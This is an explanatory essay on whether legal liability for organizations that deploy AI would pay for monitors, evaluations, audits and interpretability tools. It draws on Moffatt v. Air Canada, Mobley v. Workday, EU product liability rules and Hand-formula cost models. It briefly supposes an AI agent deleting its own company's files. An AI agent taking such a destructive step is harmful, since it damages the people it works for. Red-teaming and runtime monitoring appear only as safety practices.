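# Deployer liability as a source of demand for AI monitoring and assurance tools

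## Deployers, the tools they can buy, and the claim that liability would pay for them

A *deployer* is an organization, such as a hospital, bank or employer, that uses an AI system in its own work. A *developer* is a company that builds the AI model, or the product around it, that the deployer uses. Deployer liability is the deployer's legal duty to pay for harm that its use of the system causes. Some writers on AI policy argue that this liability could create a market for safety tools, because organizations that expect to pay for AI failures would spend money to prevent them, or at least to show that they had tried.

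An airline might offer a customer-service chatbot on its website using a language model that it rents from a developer. The developer runs the model on its own servers, and the airline adds written instructions, a copy of its fare rules and a connection to its booking system. Passengers deal only with the airline. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company deploys AI if it makes a system available for practical use, inside or outside the firm, even if it trains no model of its own. Most organizations buy AI rather than build it, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* by techUK, the British technology trade association.

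Neither company controls everything that can go wrong. The developer decides how to train the model and when to replace it with a new version, while the airline decides which questions the chatbot may answer and whether an employee checks the replies. Each has an interest in blaming the other. Salesforce, which sells AI tools to businesses, told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the president on information policy, that the customer, not Salesforce, knows how much harm a given use could do. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for the NTIA, quotes this comment along with many that take other positions.

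### Negligence, strict liability and the standard of care

Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that she can claim a bereavement discount after her flight, although the airline's rules forbid it. She buys a full-price ticket, and the airline refuses the refund. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for a error much like this one in 2024. Whether the passenger can recover the money may depend on which of two legal standards applies.

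Under *negligence*, the airline pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI policy, explains this as the care a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances, and adds that plenty of risky conduct is not negligent, because the risk has to be unreasonable. Under *strict liability*, the airline pays whether or not it took care. Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* names these as the two basic standards of US tort law, the body of mostly judge-made rules about compensation for injury. The familiar American example of strict liability is the rule for sellers of defective products. One reason courts give for that rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, is that a business is often better able to bear the loss or insure against it.

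The *standard of care* is the level of care that a court expects of a reasonable organization in the defendant's position. For doctors, it follows prevailing medical practice. Airlines have no settled practice for chatbots yet, so a court has to work out what was reasonable from precedent, expert opinion and any customs the industry has formed. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to a Lawfare article on AI developers. Once most airlines check what their chatbots tell passengers about refunds, an airline that doesn't will find it harder to argue that it was careful.

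A safety tool can save a deployer money in two ways. It can prevent errors, which means fewer claims under both negligence and strict liability. It can also provide evidence of care, which may defeat a negligence claim over an error the tool did not prevent. Strict liability removes the second saving, because proof of care is no defence.

Statutes and contracts also impose duties. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) cites a joint statement in which the Federal Trade Commission and three other US federal bodies said that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems just as they apply to other practices.

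### Four kinds of tool

*Assurance* is the work of producing evidence, for oneself or for others, about how an AI system behaves and how people manage it. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring a system, evaluating its risks, and communicating the result to people who need to rely on it.

An *evaluation* tests the system on chosen tasks, usually before release or before a new version goes live. The airline's staff might write five hundred questions about refunds, find the right answers in the fare rules, and put the questions to the chatbot to get an error rate and a list of failures. Anyone who can send the chatbot questions can run an evaluation, including an outside firm. In *red-teaming*, a hostile variant, testers try to make the system fail, for instance by coaxing it into promising money. The developer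 evaluates its model too, but its tests do not cover this airline's fare rules or instructions. An evaluation gives little information about questions it leaves out or about later versions of the model.

*Runtime monitoring* works on live conversations. The monitor receives the passenger's message, the chatbot's draft reply and any action the chatbot is about to take, such as issuing a refund. A fixed rule, a second AI model or an employee checks the draft against the fare rules. The monitor then lets the reply through, blocks it or passes the conversation to a human agent, and it can keep a record in each case. Simpler monitors block nothing but log conversations and alert staff to problems, such as passengers starting to ask about things the airline never tested. The airline can run a monitor itself or hire a supplier, because the tool needs only the messages that already pass through the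 airline's website. Monitors hold back some correct answers and let some wrong ones through, and somebody has to read the alerts.

An *audit* is a structured examination against stated criteria. Goodman uses the word only for independent examinations, and a review by the airline's own staff would carry less weight with outsiders. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), applies the accounting model to AI. The model has five parts: a relationship between the responsible organization, the practitioner who examines it and the person who will use the findings; a subject matter; criteria; evidence; and a conclusion. For the airline, the evidence would be written policies, evaluation results, the monitor's logs, staff interviews and perhaps new tests. The audit produces a written opinion. In DSSG's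 *AI Assurance Report*, a fill-in template, the auditor gives an opinion on the system as of a stated date and lists the people interviewed and the documents reviewed.

The main practical difference between an audit and a monitor is timing. A monitor runs during use and can stop a wrong answer before the passenger reads it. An auditor works afterwards or at intervals, too late to stop that answer, but may discover that no employee has opened the monitor's alerts for months. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the surrounding software or the users' behaviour changes. They recommend periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a major change or incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly.

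*Interpretability tools* explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They analyse the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. One common method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property, such as whether a request is malicious. The output may be a score, as with a probe, or an account of which internal features shaped a reply.

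An airline that rents a model over the internet can't run interpretability tools on it, because the airline doesn't hold the model's weights. The developer can run them, and so can an auditor whom the developer lets in. Brundage and colleagues include model internals in the confidential information that auditors should see, under secure arrangements, but they propose audits only for developers, not for companies that merely deploy models. If an airline wanted evidence from these tools, it would have to ask for it when negotiating the purchase.

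### The claim in five premises

The argument that liability would pay for these tools depends on five premises:

1. A substantial share of the cost of AI harm falls on deployers.
2. That cost is large enough, and likely enough, to justify the price of the tools.
3. Using the tools lowers the deployer's expected legal cost.
4. Insurers and customers can tell good tools from bad ones, and reward the good.
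5. Tools that deployers buy for this reason reduce harm.

The first three premises concern the deployer's own finances. If they hold, the airline has a financial reason to buy something. Premise 1 can fail because the victim never claims, or because a contract shifts the loss to someone else. NTIA points out that people often cannot prove, or even recognise, that an AI system harmed them. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that AI providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep up their sales. An airline with such a promise loses less when its chatbot causes harm, so it has less reason to pay for a monitor.

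Premise 2 depends on whether a tool costs less than the liability it would prevent, and an airline that occasionally refunds a few hundred dollars may find that the tool costs more.

Premise 3 is less obvious than it looks, because the tools' records can both help and hurt a deployer. The law firm DLA Piper told NTIA that accountability measures reduce potential liability by showing that an organization was diligent. Yet Goodman also expects better information about AI systems to make it easier for injured people to bring cases. The same log can have both effects. For example, a log showing that the airline caught ninety-nine false answers about refunds would also show that the airline knew its chatbot gave them.

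Premises 4 and 5 concern what the deployer buys and whether it makes anyone safer. The airline might, for example, have a choice between a monitor that checks every answer about refunds and a certificate at a tenth of the price. If its insurer gives the same discount for either and its corporate customers cannot tell the difference, the airline has a strong reason to buy the certificate. The British market gives some reason for concern. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) called the quality of the goods and services on that market unclear, and cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

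Even a good tool may do little good if the buyer wants it only to document that it took precautions. The Future Society, a policy organization, warned NTIA about "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits in order to escape liability. It did not count cases, but the pattern resembles defensive medicine, in which doctors give or withhold care mainly to lower the risk of a lawsuit. It is quite possible that premises 1 to 3 are true and premise 5 is false, in which case liability would lead companies to buy a great deal of assurance that adds very little safety.

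### Where the idea comes from

The policy version of the idea took shape in Britain, where CDEI put "generating demand for assurance" first among six priorities in 2021. It found that demand then came mainly from companies' worries about their reputations and from developers' own efforts to build AI responsibly. It listed regulators' interest, customers' expectations and concern over who would be liable for harms as newer pressures. For most industries, CDEI expected the main motive in a mature market to be buyers' desire to know that their systems worked. It also warned of "ethics washing", where companies choose the assurance that flatters them. Later British policy tried to raise demand largely through information. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), promised an online platform to explain assurance to firms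 unaware of the risks or of the services on offer.

Goodman's report for NTIA, published in March 2024 after a consultation that drew more than 1,400 comments, gives liability a more definite role. It describes accountability as a chain in which disclosure and documentation make independent evaluation possible, and evaluations then feed into consequences, including liability, regulation and buyers' choices. The report treats how AI liability should work as largely beyond its scope, and it leaves open who should pay, in what shares, and whether fault should matter.

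Brundage and colleagues come closer to the full argument. They reason that if audits provide valuable information and some risks remain uninsured, clearer ownership of AI risk would give businesses a financial motive to prefer audited models, and developers would seek audits to win those customers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, also identifies liability as a driver of demand in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, alongside regulation and market expectations.

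Relying on liability is appealing largely because no regulator has to decide which monitor suits an airline and which suits a hospital, or revise the list each time the models change. Deployers buy the tools with their own money and bear the loss if they choose badly. Tomei and colleagues make the general case for market mechanisms, arguing that they come with their own enforcement and incentives, whereas critics attack AI regulation as bad for competition and growth. Liability law is also attractive because it already exists.

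Hardly anyone in this literature would rely on liability alone. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society, and Goodman recommends that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI where needed. Liability still requires official judgment about which safeguards are good enough, but it moves that judgment to the courts, which decide after the harm, one case at a time, whether what the deployer bought amounted to reasonable care.

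## Who pays when a deployed AI system causes harm

The first of the five premises is that a substantial share of the cost of AI harm falls on deployers. The victim bears the loss at first, and a successful claim may move it to the deployer, the developer or both. Sometimes the deployer is the victim. If an AI agent deletes its own company's files, the company pays under any legal rule. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) treats such losses separately from legal liability. They give companies a reason to buy safety tools even without liability law.

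### Five routes to the deployer

A deployer can be negligent in how it chooses, sets up or supervises an AI system. Courts ask whether a company took reasonable care in deployment and supervision, according to a report by the insurance broker WTW, summarised in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*. WTW also expects model developers, data suppliers, system integrators and end users to dispute who caused a given loss. In a US suit against the Norfolk Southern railway, the plaintiffs alleged that harm was foreseeable because the company relied on automated assessments of its track instead of physical safety measures such as fencing. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) includes the case in its review of 559 US federal court opinions involving AI.

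A deployer may also have to pay for harm its staff cause. Courts in the United States, Canada and Britain generally hold an employer liable when an employee is negligent at work, even if the employer hired and trained that person carefully. If a junior lawyer files a brief containing cases that a chatbot invented and the client loses money as a result, the client has to prove that the lawyer was careless, but not that the firm's management was at fault. Without a careless employee, as when a system sends a wrong answer that no one was supposed to check, the victim has to show that the company itself was at fault. Removing people from a process may therefore reduce a company's exposure to claims based on employee negligence, while making it easier to argue that the company failed to supervise.

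A company that gives customers false information may be liable for misrepresentation, as Air Canada was.

Discrimination law applies to employers, landlords and lenders that use AI to make decisions about people. Under US federal employment law, an applicant can sue over a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate business justification, even if nobody intended that result. This is called *disparate impact*. It makes little difference whether the employer wrote or bought the software. In a case of intentional discrimination, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup for using software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

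Privacy statutes are a fifth route to liability. A student sued Cleveland State University over the AI system it used to watch students taking exams, and employers of truck drivers have faced claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law for analysing drivers' faces on video. That law sets a sum for each violation, so claimants do not have to prove a financial loss. Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, describes "digital wiretapping" suits over website tools, including chatbots, with Nike among the defendants. Plaintiffs usually argue that the tool lets an outside company record a visitor's conversation without consent. A monitor that checks a chatbot's answers for accuracy would not prevent these claims, because the deployer can face them even if every answer is correct.

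### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount within the week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

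To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made a wrong statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

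Two other defences failed. Air Canada argued that the customer could have found the correct rule by following a link, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never filed them, so it could not prove what they were. A deployer that produced its terms might succeed, leaving the customer to bear the loss.

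Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or what it had done to keep the answers accurate. The tribunal concluded that the airline had not taken reasonable care because the chatbot's answer was wrong and the airline had not justified it. The legal test was negligence, but the result was close to strict liability for a deployer that offers no evidence of its precautions.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the ruling does not bind other courts. The ruling is good evidence that a deployer can lose such a case, but not that losing is expensive. Even if the chatbot had misled thousands of passengers, Air Canada would have paid only those who noticed, kept a screenshot and spent months pursuing a few hundred dollars, as Moffatt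 did.

### Suing the vendor instead

No supplier of the chatbot took part in Moffatt's case, but in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, the supplier is the only defendant. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's recruitment software. Derek Mobley alleges that its AI recommendations had a disparate impact on applicants by race, age and disability. He argues that employers made Workday their agent by handing it part of their hiring, and US discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. He does not claim that Workday was his employer, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains.

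The court let this theory proceed in July 2024. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed the age claims to go forward as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. Three more named plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and FaithLinh Rowe, have since joined, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

Workday has lost several procedural arguments in 2026. In June the court ruled that claims under California law could continue because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. In July it refused to let the company immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. An order of 6 March drew much comment, but Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that it had changed very little.

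On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to break up the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

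Workday argues that it is a software vendor and that its customers, the deployers, made the decisions in dispute. It says each customer switches on and configures the features, and the customer's recruiters and managers choose whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If the court accepts that the employers made the decisions, anyone who later sues an employer could use Workday's defence to support their case.

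A win for Mobley would not release the employers either, because an agent is normally liable in addition to the organization it acts for. It could still reduce what employers pay in practice, because a suit against one vendor can combine thousands of claims that would be too small to bring separately against hundreds of employers. Yu and Hutson found 37 class actions among the opinions they studied, and they note that such suits bring forward claims that would otherwise fail for procedural or economic reasons. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have good reason to sue the vendor whenever a court will let them.

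### The EU's rules for producers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, imposes strict liability on manufacturers and, in some circumstances, on importers and others in the supply chain. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems that customers use over the internet. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

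Under the directive, an organization that only uses a product is not its manufacturer, but it can become one in at least two ways that matter for AI. The first is to have a product designed or made, or to present itself as the manufacturer by putting its own name on the product. The second is to substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then put it on the market or into service. Product safety rules, such as those in the EU AI Act, may determine whether a modification is substantial. Where they set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

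A delivery company that buys warehouse robots and enters its own floor plans, as the manufacturer intended, remains a user, and a worker injured by a defective robot would claim against the manufacturer. If the company retrains the navigation model so that the robots can travel on public pavements, it probably takes on the manufacturer's liability for injuries to pedestrians. The line between use and modification will be harder to draw for software. Writing instructions for a rented chatbot looks like ordinary use, whereas training a general model further for a medical purpose that its developer excluded looks like modification. Many cases will fall between these two, and court rulings are probably years away.

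The directive also leaves out most of the harms described so far. It covers individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property other than property used only for work, and the loss of personal data files. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breach of privacy are not enough by themselves for a claim, so neither Moffatt nor Mobley could have used it. For those harms, a European claimant must rely on national rules on fault and contract, or on discrimination and data protection law. These can make the deployer directly liable.

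The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise. For users of high-risk systems, that fault could have been a failure to monitor the system as its instructions required, which would have tied deployer liability directly to runtime monitoring. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Deployers in the EU still face fault-based claims, but claimants have to prove causation under ordinary national rules, often without access to the system's records.

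### What vendor contracts leave with the deployer

A deployer that has paid a victim may try to recover the money from its vendor, but their contract usually limits how much it can get. Business software contracts commonly include a *liability cap*, a ceiling on what the vendor owes the customer, often equal to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used such caps in their standard terms for businesses. These contracts also tend to exclude indirect losses and disclaim any promise that the system's output will be accurate.

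Suppose an employer pays $50,000 a year for a screening tool, and a group of rejected applicants wins $2 million from the employer. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the employer can recover at most $50,000 from the vendor and bears the remaining $1.95 million. It may recover nothing if the contract excludes this kind of loss. The cap does not bind the applicants, who never signed the contract, so they could have sued the vendor too.

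Indemnities can shift liability from the deployer back to the developer. Whether the unlimited ones that Tomei and colleagues reported undercut premise 1 depends largely on which claims they cover. Large model developers' standard indemnity covers intellectual property claims. It would protect an airline if an author complained that its chatbot had reproduced a book, but not if a passenger complained about a wrong answer on refunds. It also would not protect an employer if an applicant complained that its software had ranked them too low. Copyright owners often pursue the developer anyway. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which ended a suit by authors over the company's use of their books.

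Customers often have to indemnify the vendor against claims that arise from how they use the system. A large bank can negotiate these terms, but a dental practice that accepts standard terms online cannot, and it is also less able to pay for monitoring. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* similarly reports that deployers of third-party AI tools are "shouldering most of the risk".

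Caps therefore support premise 1, because they leave losses with the deployer once a claim has reached it. They also give the developer, the company best placed to fix the model, less reason to fix it, because a customer's lawsuit may cost the developer no more than one year's fees.

### What the records of incidents and lawsuits show

The data so far show little sign that deployers pay for a large share of AI harm. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which the deployers that insurance brokers serve, mostly ordinary businesses, "barely register" so far. Deepfakes and copyright suits dominate the study, and neither produces many claims against ordinary deployers. The person who makes a deepfake is often anonymous. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) supports this with a different set of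 cases, in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of incidents, and 80% of those incidents involved deepfakes.

Yu and Hutson's review suggests the opposite. They searched a government archive for federal court opinions with the words "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages, discarded those in which AI was not central, and used a language model to classify the remaining 559, including whether each party owned the AI system, used it or was affected by it. People checked a sample of 70 opinions and agreed closely with the model's labels. The table shows how often affected people sued users and owners.

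| Subject of dispute | Opinions | Affected people suing AI users | Affected people suing AI owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | 86 | 48 | 46 |
| Data protection | 43 | 14 | 26 |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 12 | 15 |
| Discrimination and bias | 22 | 14 | 7 |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 5 or fewer | 29 |

Outside intellectual property, the two columns total 88 and 94, although one opinion can count in both. By these figures, users are defendants about as often as owners, and twice as often in discrimination cases.

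However, the label "user" is broader than "deployer". It includes whoever sent robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice, and a business that allegedly lied about using AI to raise its customers' revenue. Such defendants would not buy a monitor to avoid being sued. The consumer protection row, which has the largest numbers, contains many such disputes. The discrimination and data protection rows are therefore a better guide to what a hospital or an employer faces. Together they contain 28 opinions against users, from an archive whose earliest relevant cases date from 2006. Sellers's description is roughly right for ordinary businesses, even though Yu and Hutson's totals seem inconsistent with it.

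Published opinions are a poor measure of cost. A case that settles early may never produce one, and Yu and Hutson left out state courts, where many injury and contract claims go. Trout and colleagues note that the public record is incomplete because many AI cases settle out of court or end years after the event. Lawsuit counts also vary widely by source. Trout and colleagues count 173 generative AI suits filed from 2023 to 2025, while the report in Risk & Insurance lists more than 700 in the United States from 2020 to 2025. Incident databases are incomplete too, because they draw on news coverage. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) warns that they miss repairs organizations make privately, which could include a customer refund or a software patch.

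Hidden settlements should still show up in insurers' claims, because insurers pay many of them. A survey by the insurance broker EPIC found AI-related claims emerging in the market for law firms' liability insurance and underwriters reporting higher losses (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). Law firms may be seeing such claims earlier than other businesses because their clients can sue them for bad work under long-settled rules, and a judge who discovers an invented citation usually exposes it in public. In other lines of business, an insurer might record a claim over a chatbot's bad advice as ordinary professional negligence, with no mention of AI.

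Delay also explains part of the gap. The Mobley suit dates from 2023, and its class certification hearing is set for 2027. Many businesses first gave AI systems consequential work only in the past two years, so a good share of the resulting disputes would not have reached judgment yet. *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment* (Carolino, 2026) reports a finding by the consulting firm J.S. Held that AI litigation is already shifting from how developers build systems to how the systems behave after deployment. Trout and colleagues also see severity rising, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. J.S. Held sells expert services to litigants and Trout works for a company that insures AI, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. The trend they describe is plausible, but neither source shows how much deployers have paid.

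Premise 1 is better supported as a statement of law than as a statement about money already spent. Deployers can be liable in several ways, and vendor contracts usually leave them to bear most of their losses. Employers and companies that handle biometric data have the clearest exposure, because the statutes apply to them directly and let many people claim at once. When an airline's chatbot is faulty, the victims still bear most of the cost, since few of them will spend fifteen months pursuing a claim for $812.

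## When avoided liability makes a tool worth its price

A deployer that buys tools only to reduce its legal costs will stop when the next tool costs more than the liability it removes. Courts make a similar comparison in negligence cases, but they count all of the victims' losses, not just the amount the deployer expects to pay.

### The Hand formula

The legal version comes from an accident in New York harbour in January 1944. A tug's crew checked the moorings of a row of barges and cast off a line, and six barges soon broke adrift. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

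In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke away and sank should bear part of the loss. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand thought it fair to require an attendant during the working hours of daylight, because barges were constantly being moved in a crowded harbour, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He left open whether an attendant had to stay at night, since custom might settle that.

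Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the usual modern formula, as Perry (2024) gives it, compares a precaution's cost with the expected loss it would prevent. Perry objects that the formula ignores harm that precautions do to other people. For example, an airline's monitor may delay passengers by blocking correct answers, but the airline's costs don't include their lost time. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, argues that even if courts apply the formula perfectly, a firm that takes every justified precaution pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it does too much of the risky activity.

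### Why both legal standards can produce the right amount of care

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the economists' model. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society, x\*, minimizes x + p(x)h.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for its care and for every accident, so its expected cost is x + p(x)h. It chooses x\*, which minimizes that cost, without a court setting a standard of care. Under negligence, suppose that courts set the standard at x\*. A firm that meets the standard pays only x\*. A firm that spends less also pays for accidents, so its expected cost is at least x\* + p(x\*)h, which is more than x\*. The firm therefore chooses x\* under negligence too.

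This result supports the hope that liability will sell safety tools, but it assumes that victims are fully compensated and that firms can pay. Negligence also requires the court to know which precautions the firm should have taken and which it took. If a judge cannot tell how often employees read a monitor's alerts, the standard of care will not cover it, and the firm has less reason to make them read the alerts. Strict liability avoids that problem because the court only has to measure the harm.

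### A monitor and a certificate

Suppose a company's chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations a year, and 100 of them go wrong and cost a customer $5,000 each, for a total harm of $500,000. A monitor costs $60,000 a year and prevents 60% of that harm, or $300,000. Under the Hand formula, the company should buy the monitor because it costs a fifth of the harm it would prevent.

Whether the company wants to buy the monitor depends on how much of their losses customers recover. Assume for now that the monitor lowers legal costs only by preventing errors. If customers recover 10% of their losses, the monitor saves the company $30,000, which is half its price. The company breaks even at 20%. At 30%, its expected liability is $150,000, the monitor reduces this by $90,000, and the company comes out $30,000 ahead.

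Now suppose a consultant sells a certificate for $10,000 a year. It prevents no errors, but it makes the company look careful and halves what claimants receive. At 30% the certificate saves $75,000, for a net gain of $65,000. Because each error would now cost the company half as much, the monitor's saving falls from $90,000 to $45,000, which is less than the monitor's price.

| What the company buys | Cost of tools | Expected payouts | Company's total cost | Harm to customers |
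|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Monitor | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| Certificate | $10,000 | $75,000 | $85,000 | $500,000 |
| Both | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Buying only the certificate is the cheapest choice for the company but the worst for its customers, who suffer as much harm as before and recover half as much money. It is the cheapest choice when between 4% and 40% of the harm leads to claims that the company would have to pay without the certificate. Above 40%, the company buys both the certificate and the monitor. The certificate therefore doubles the share of harm that must lead to successful claims before the company buys a monitor. At 30%, a certificate that cuts payouts by more than a third is enough to make the monitor a bad buy.

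In practice, certificates vary in how much they prove, but Krawiec found that US law in several fields reduces liability for organizations with "effective" compliance structures, despite little evidence that those structures deter misconduct.

Economists use *avoidance* to mean spending that lowers liability without lowering harm. *Precaution v. avoidance* concludes that negligence works better than strict liability when firms can spend money on both care and avoidance. To see why with the invented company, suppose a court treats the monitor as the required care and orders a company without one to pay for all its errors. The company pays $60,000 with the monitor and $85,000 with the certificate alone, so it buys the monitor. This works only if the court can see that the certificate doesn't reduce harm. If the judge accepts the certificate as proof of care, the company escapes all liability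 for $10,000.

### Victims who never sue

In Shavell's model, a victim sues only if the harm exceeds the cost of suing, without considering that the threat of a lawsuit would make injurers more careful. In his example, an accident does harm of 100, a lawsuit costs the victim 200, and a precaution costing 1 would cut the chance of the accident from 100% to 1%. Nobody sues, so the injurer takes no precaution and society loses 100. If victims were sure to sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the total expected cost, including lawsuits, would be 4.

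Chatbot errors seem likely to follow this pattern, since many of them cost a customer less than a lawyer would. Proving a claim is another obstacle. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem for people who use AI legal services, often because they can't afford a lawyer. To recover anything, they have to prove a technical failure and often get past contract terms that limit the provider's liability.

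Claims cost a company more than its payouts, because it also pays its own lawyers. Shavell cites estimates that for every dollar that reaches a victim, the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration, counting both sides and the courts. If the invented company's lawyers cost 50 cents for each dollar it pays out, the monitor breaks even when about 13% of the harm leads to paid claims, instead of 20%.

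Courts could also raise damages to make up for the missing claims. If only 30% of victims collect, the company would, under Shavell's rule, pay each of those victims the harm divided by 0.3, or about $16,667 for a $5,000 loss. Its expected liability would return to $500,000, and it would buy the monitor. It would also buy the certificate, which would now save it more money but still not protect customers. Friehe (2010), in *On Avoidance Activities After Accidents*, shows that damages above the harm can leave society worse off when injurers are able to spend on avoidance.

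### Vague standards

Uncertainty about what courts require can lead firms to spend too much on care as well as too little. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) analyses a firm that must choose its level of risk before it knows what standard a court will apply. The firm might escape liability despite being careless, which reduces its reason to take care. But a little more care also improves its chance of paying nothing, and that gain can be worth far more than the harm the extra care prevents.

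Let F be the probability that a court finds the firm liable at the socially best level of risk, and L the expected harm at that level, which the firm must pay for if found liable. The firm spends too much on care when F′L is greater than (1 − F)L′, where F′ and L′ are the rates at which F and L rise as the firm takes more risk. The firm is therefore likely to overspend when the potential damages are large and a small change in its conduct greatly changes its chance of being found liable. Calfee and Craswell show that this can happen even when courts are right on average and err equally in both directions.

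The same hypothetical company could make either mistake. Suppose its lawyers think there is only a 30% chance that a court would find it negligent for leaving its chatbot unmonitored, since few companies monitor theirs. Its expected liability is then $45,000, so it does not buy the monitor, even though the monitor would prevent $300,000 of harm.

Suppose instead that every court would hold the company liable for running a chatbot without a monitor, and that half would also find the monitor inadequate unless employees reviewed its decisions. With the monitor alone, $200,000 of harm and $60,000 of claims remain, and the company expects to pay half of those claims, or $30,000. Human review costs another $20,000 and prevents only $10,000 of harm, but it satisfies every court. The company buys it to avoid the $30,000, and society is $10,000 worse off.

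The liability a tool avoids depends heavily on how courts measure damages. Calfee and Craswell found that firms never overspend if a negligent firm pays only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. Under that rule, the company without human review would risk paying claims on $10,000 of harm, or $3,000 at the 30% rate, and would have no reason to hire the reviewers. Calfee and Craswell note that courts often use this narrower measure when they know exactly what harm would have occurred even with proper care. A court might well know this for a chatbot, because an expert can run the recorded conversation through the safeguard that the company failed to buy.

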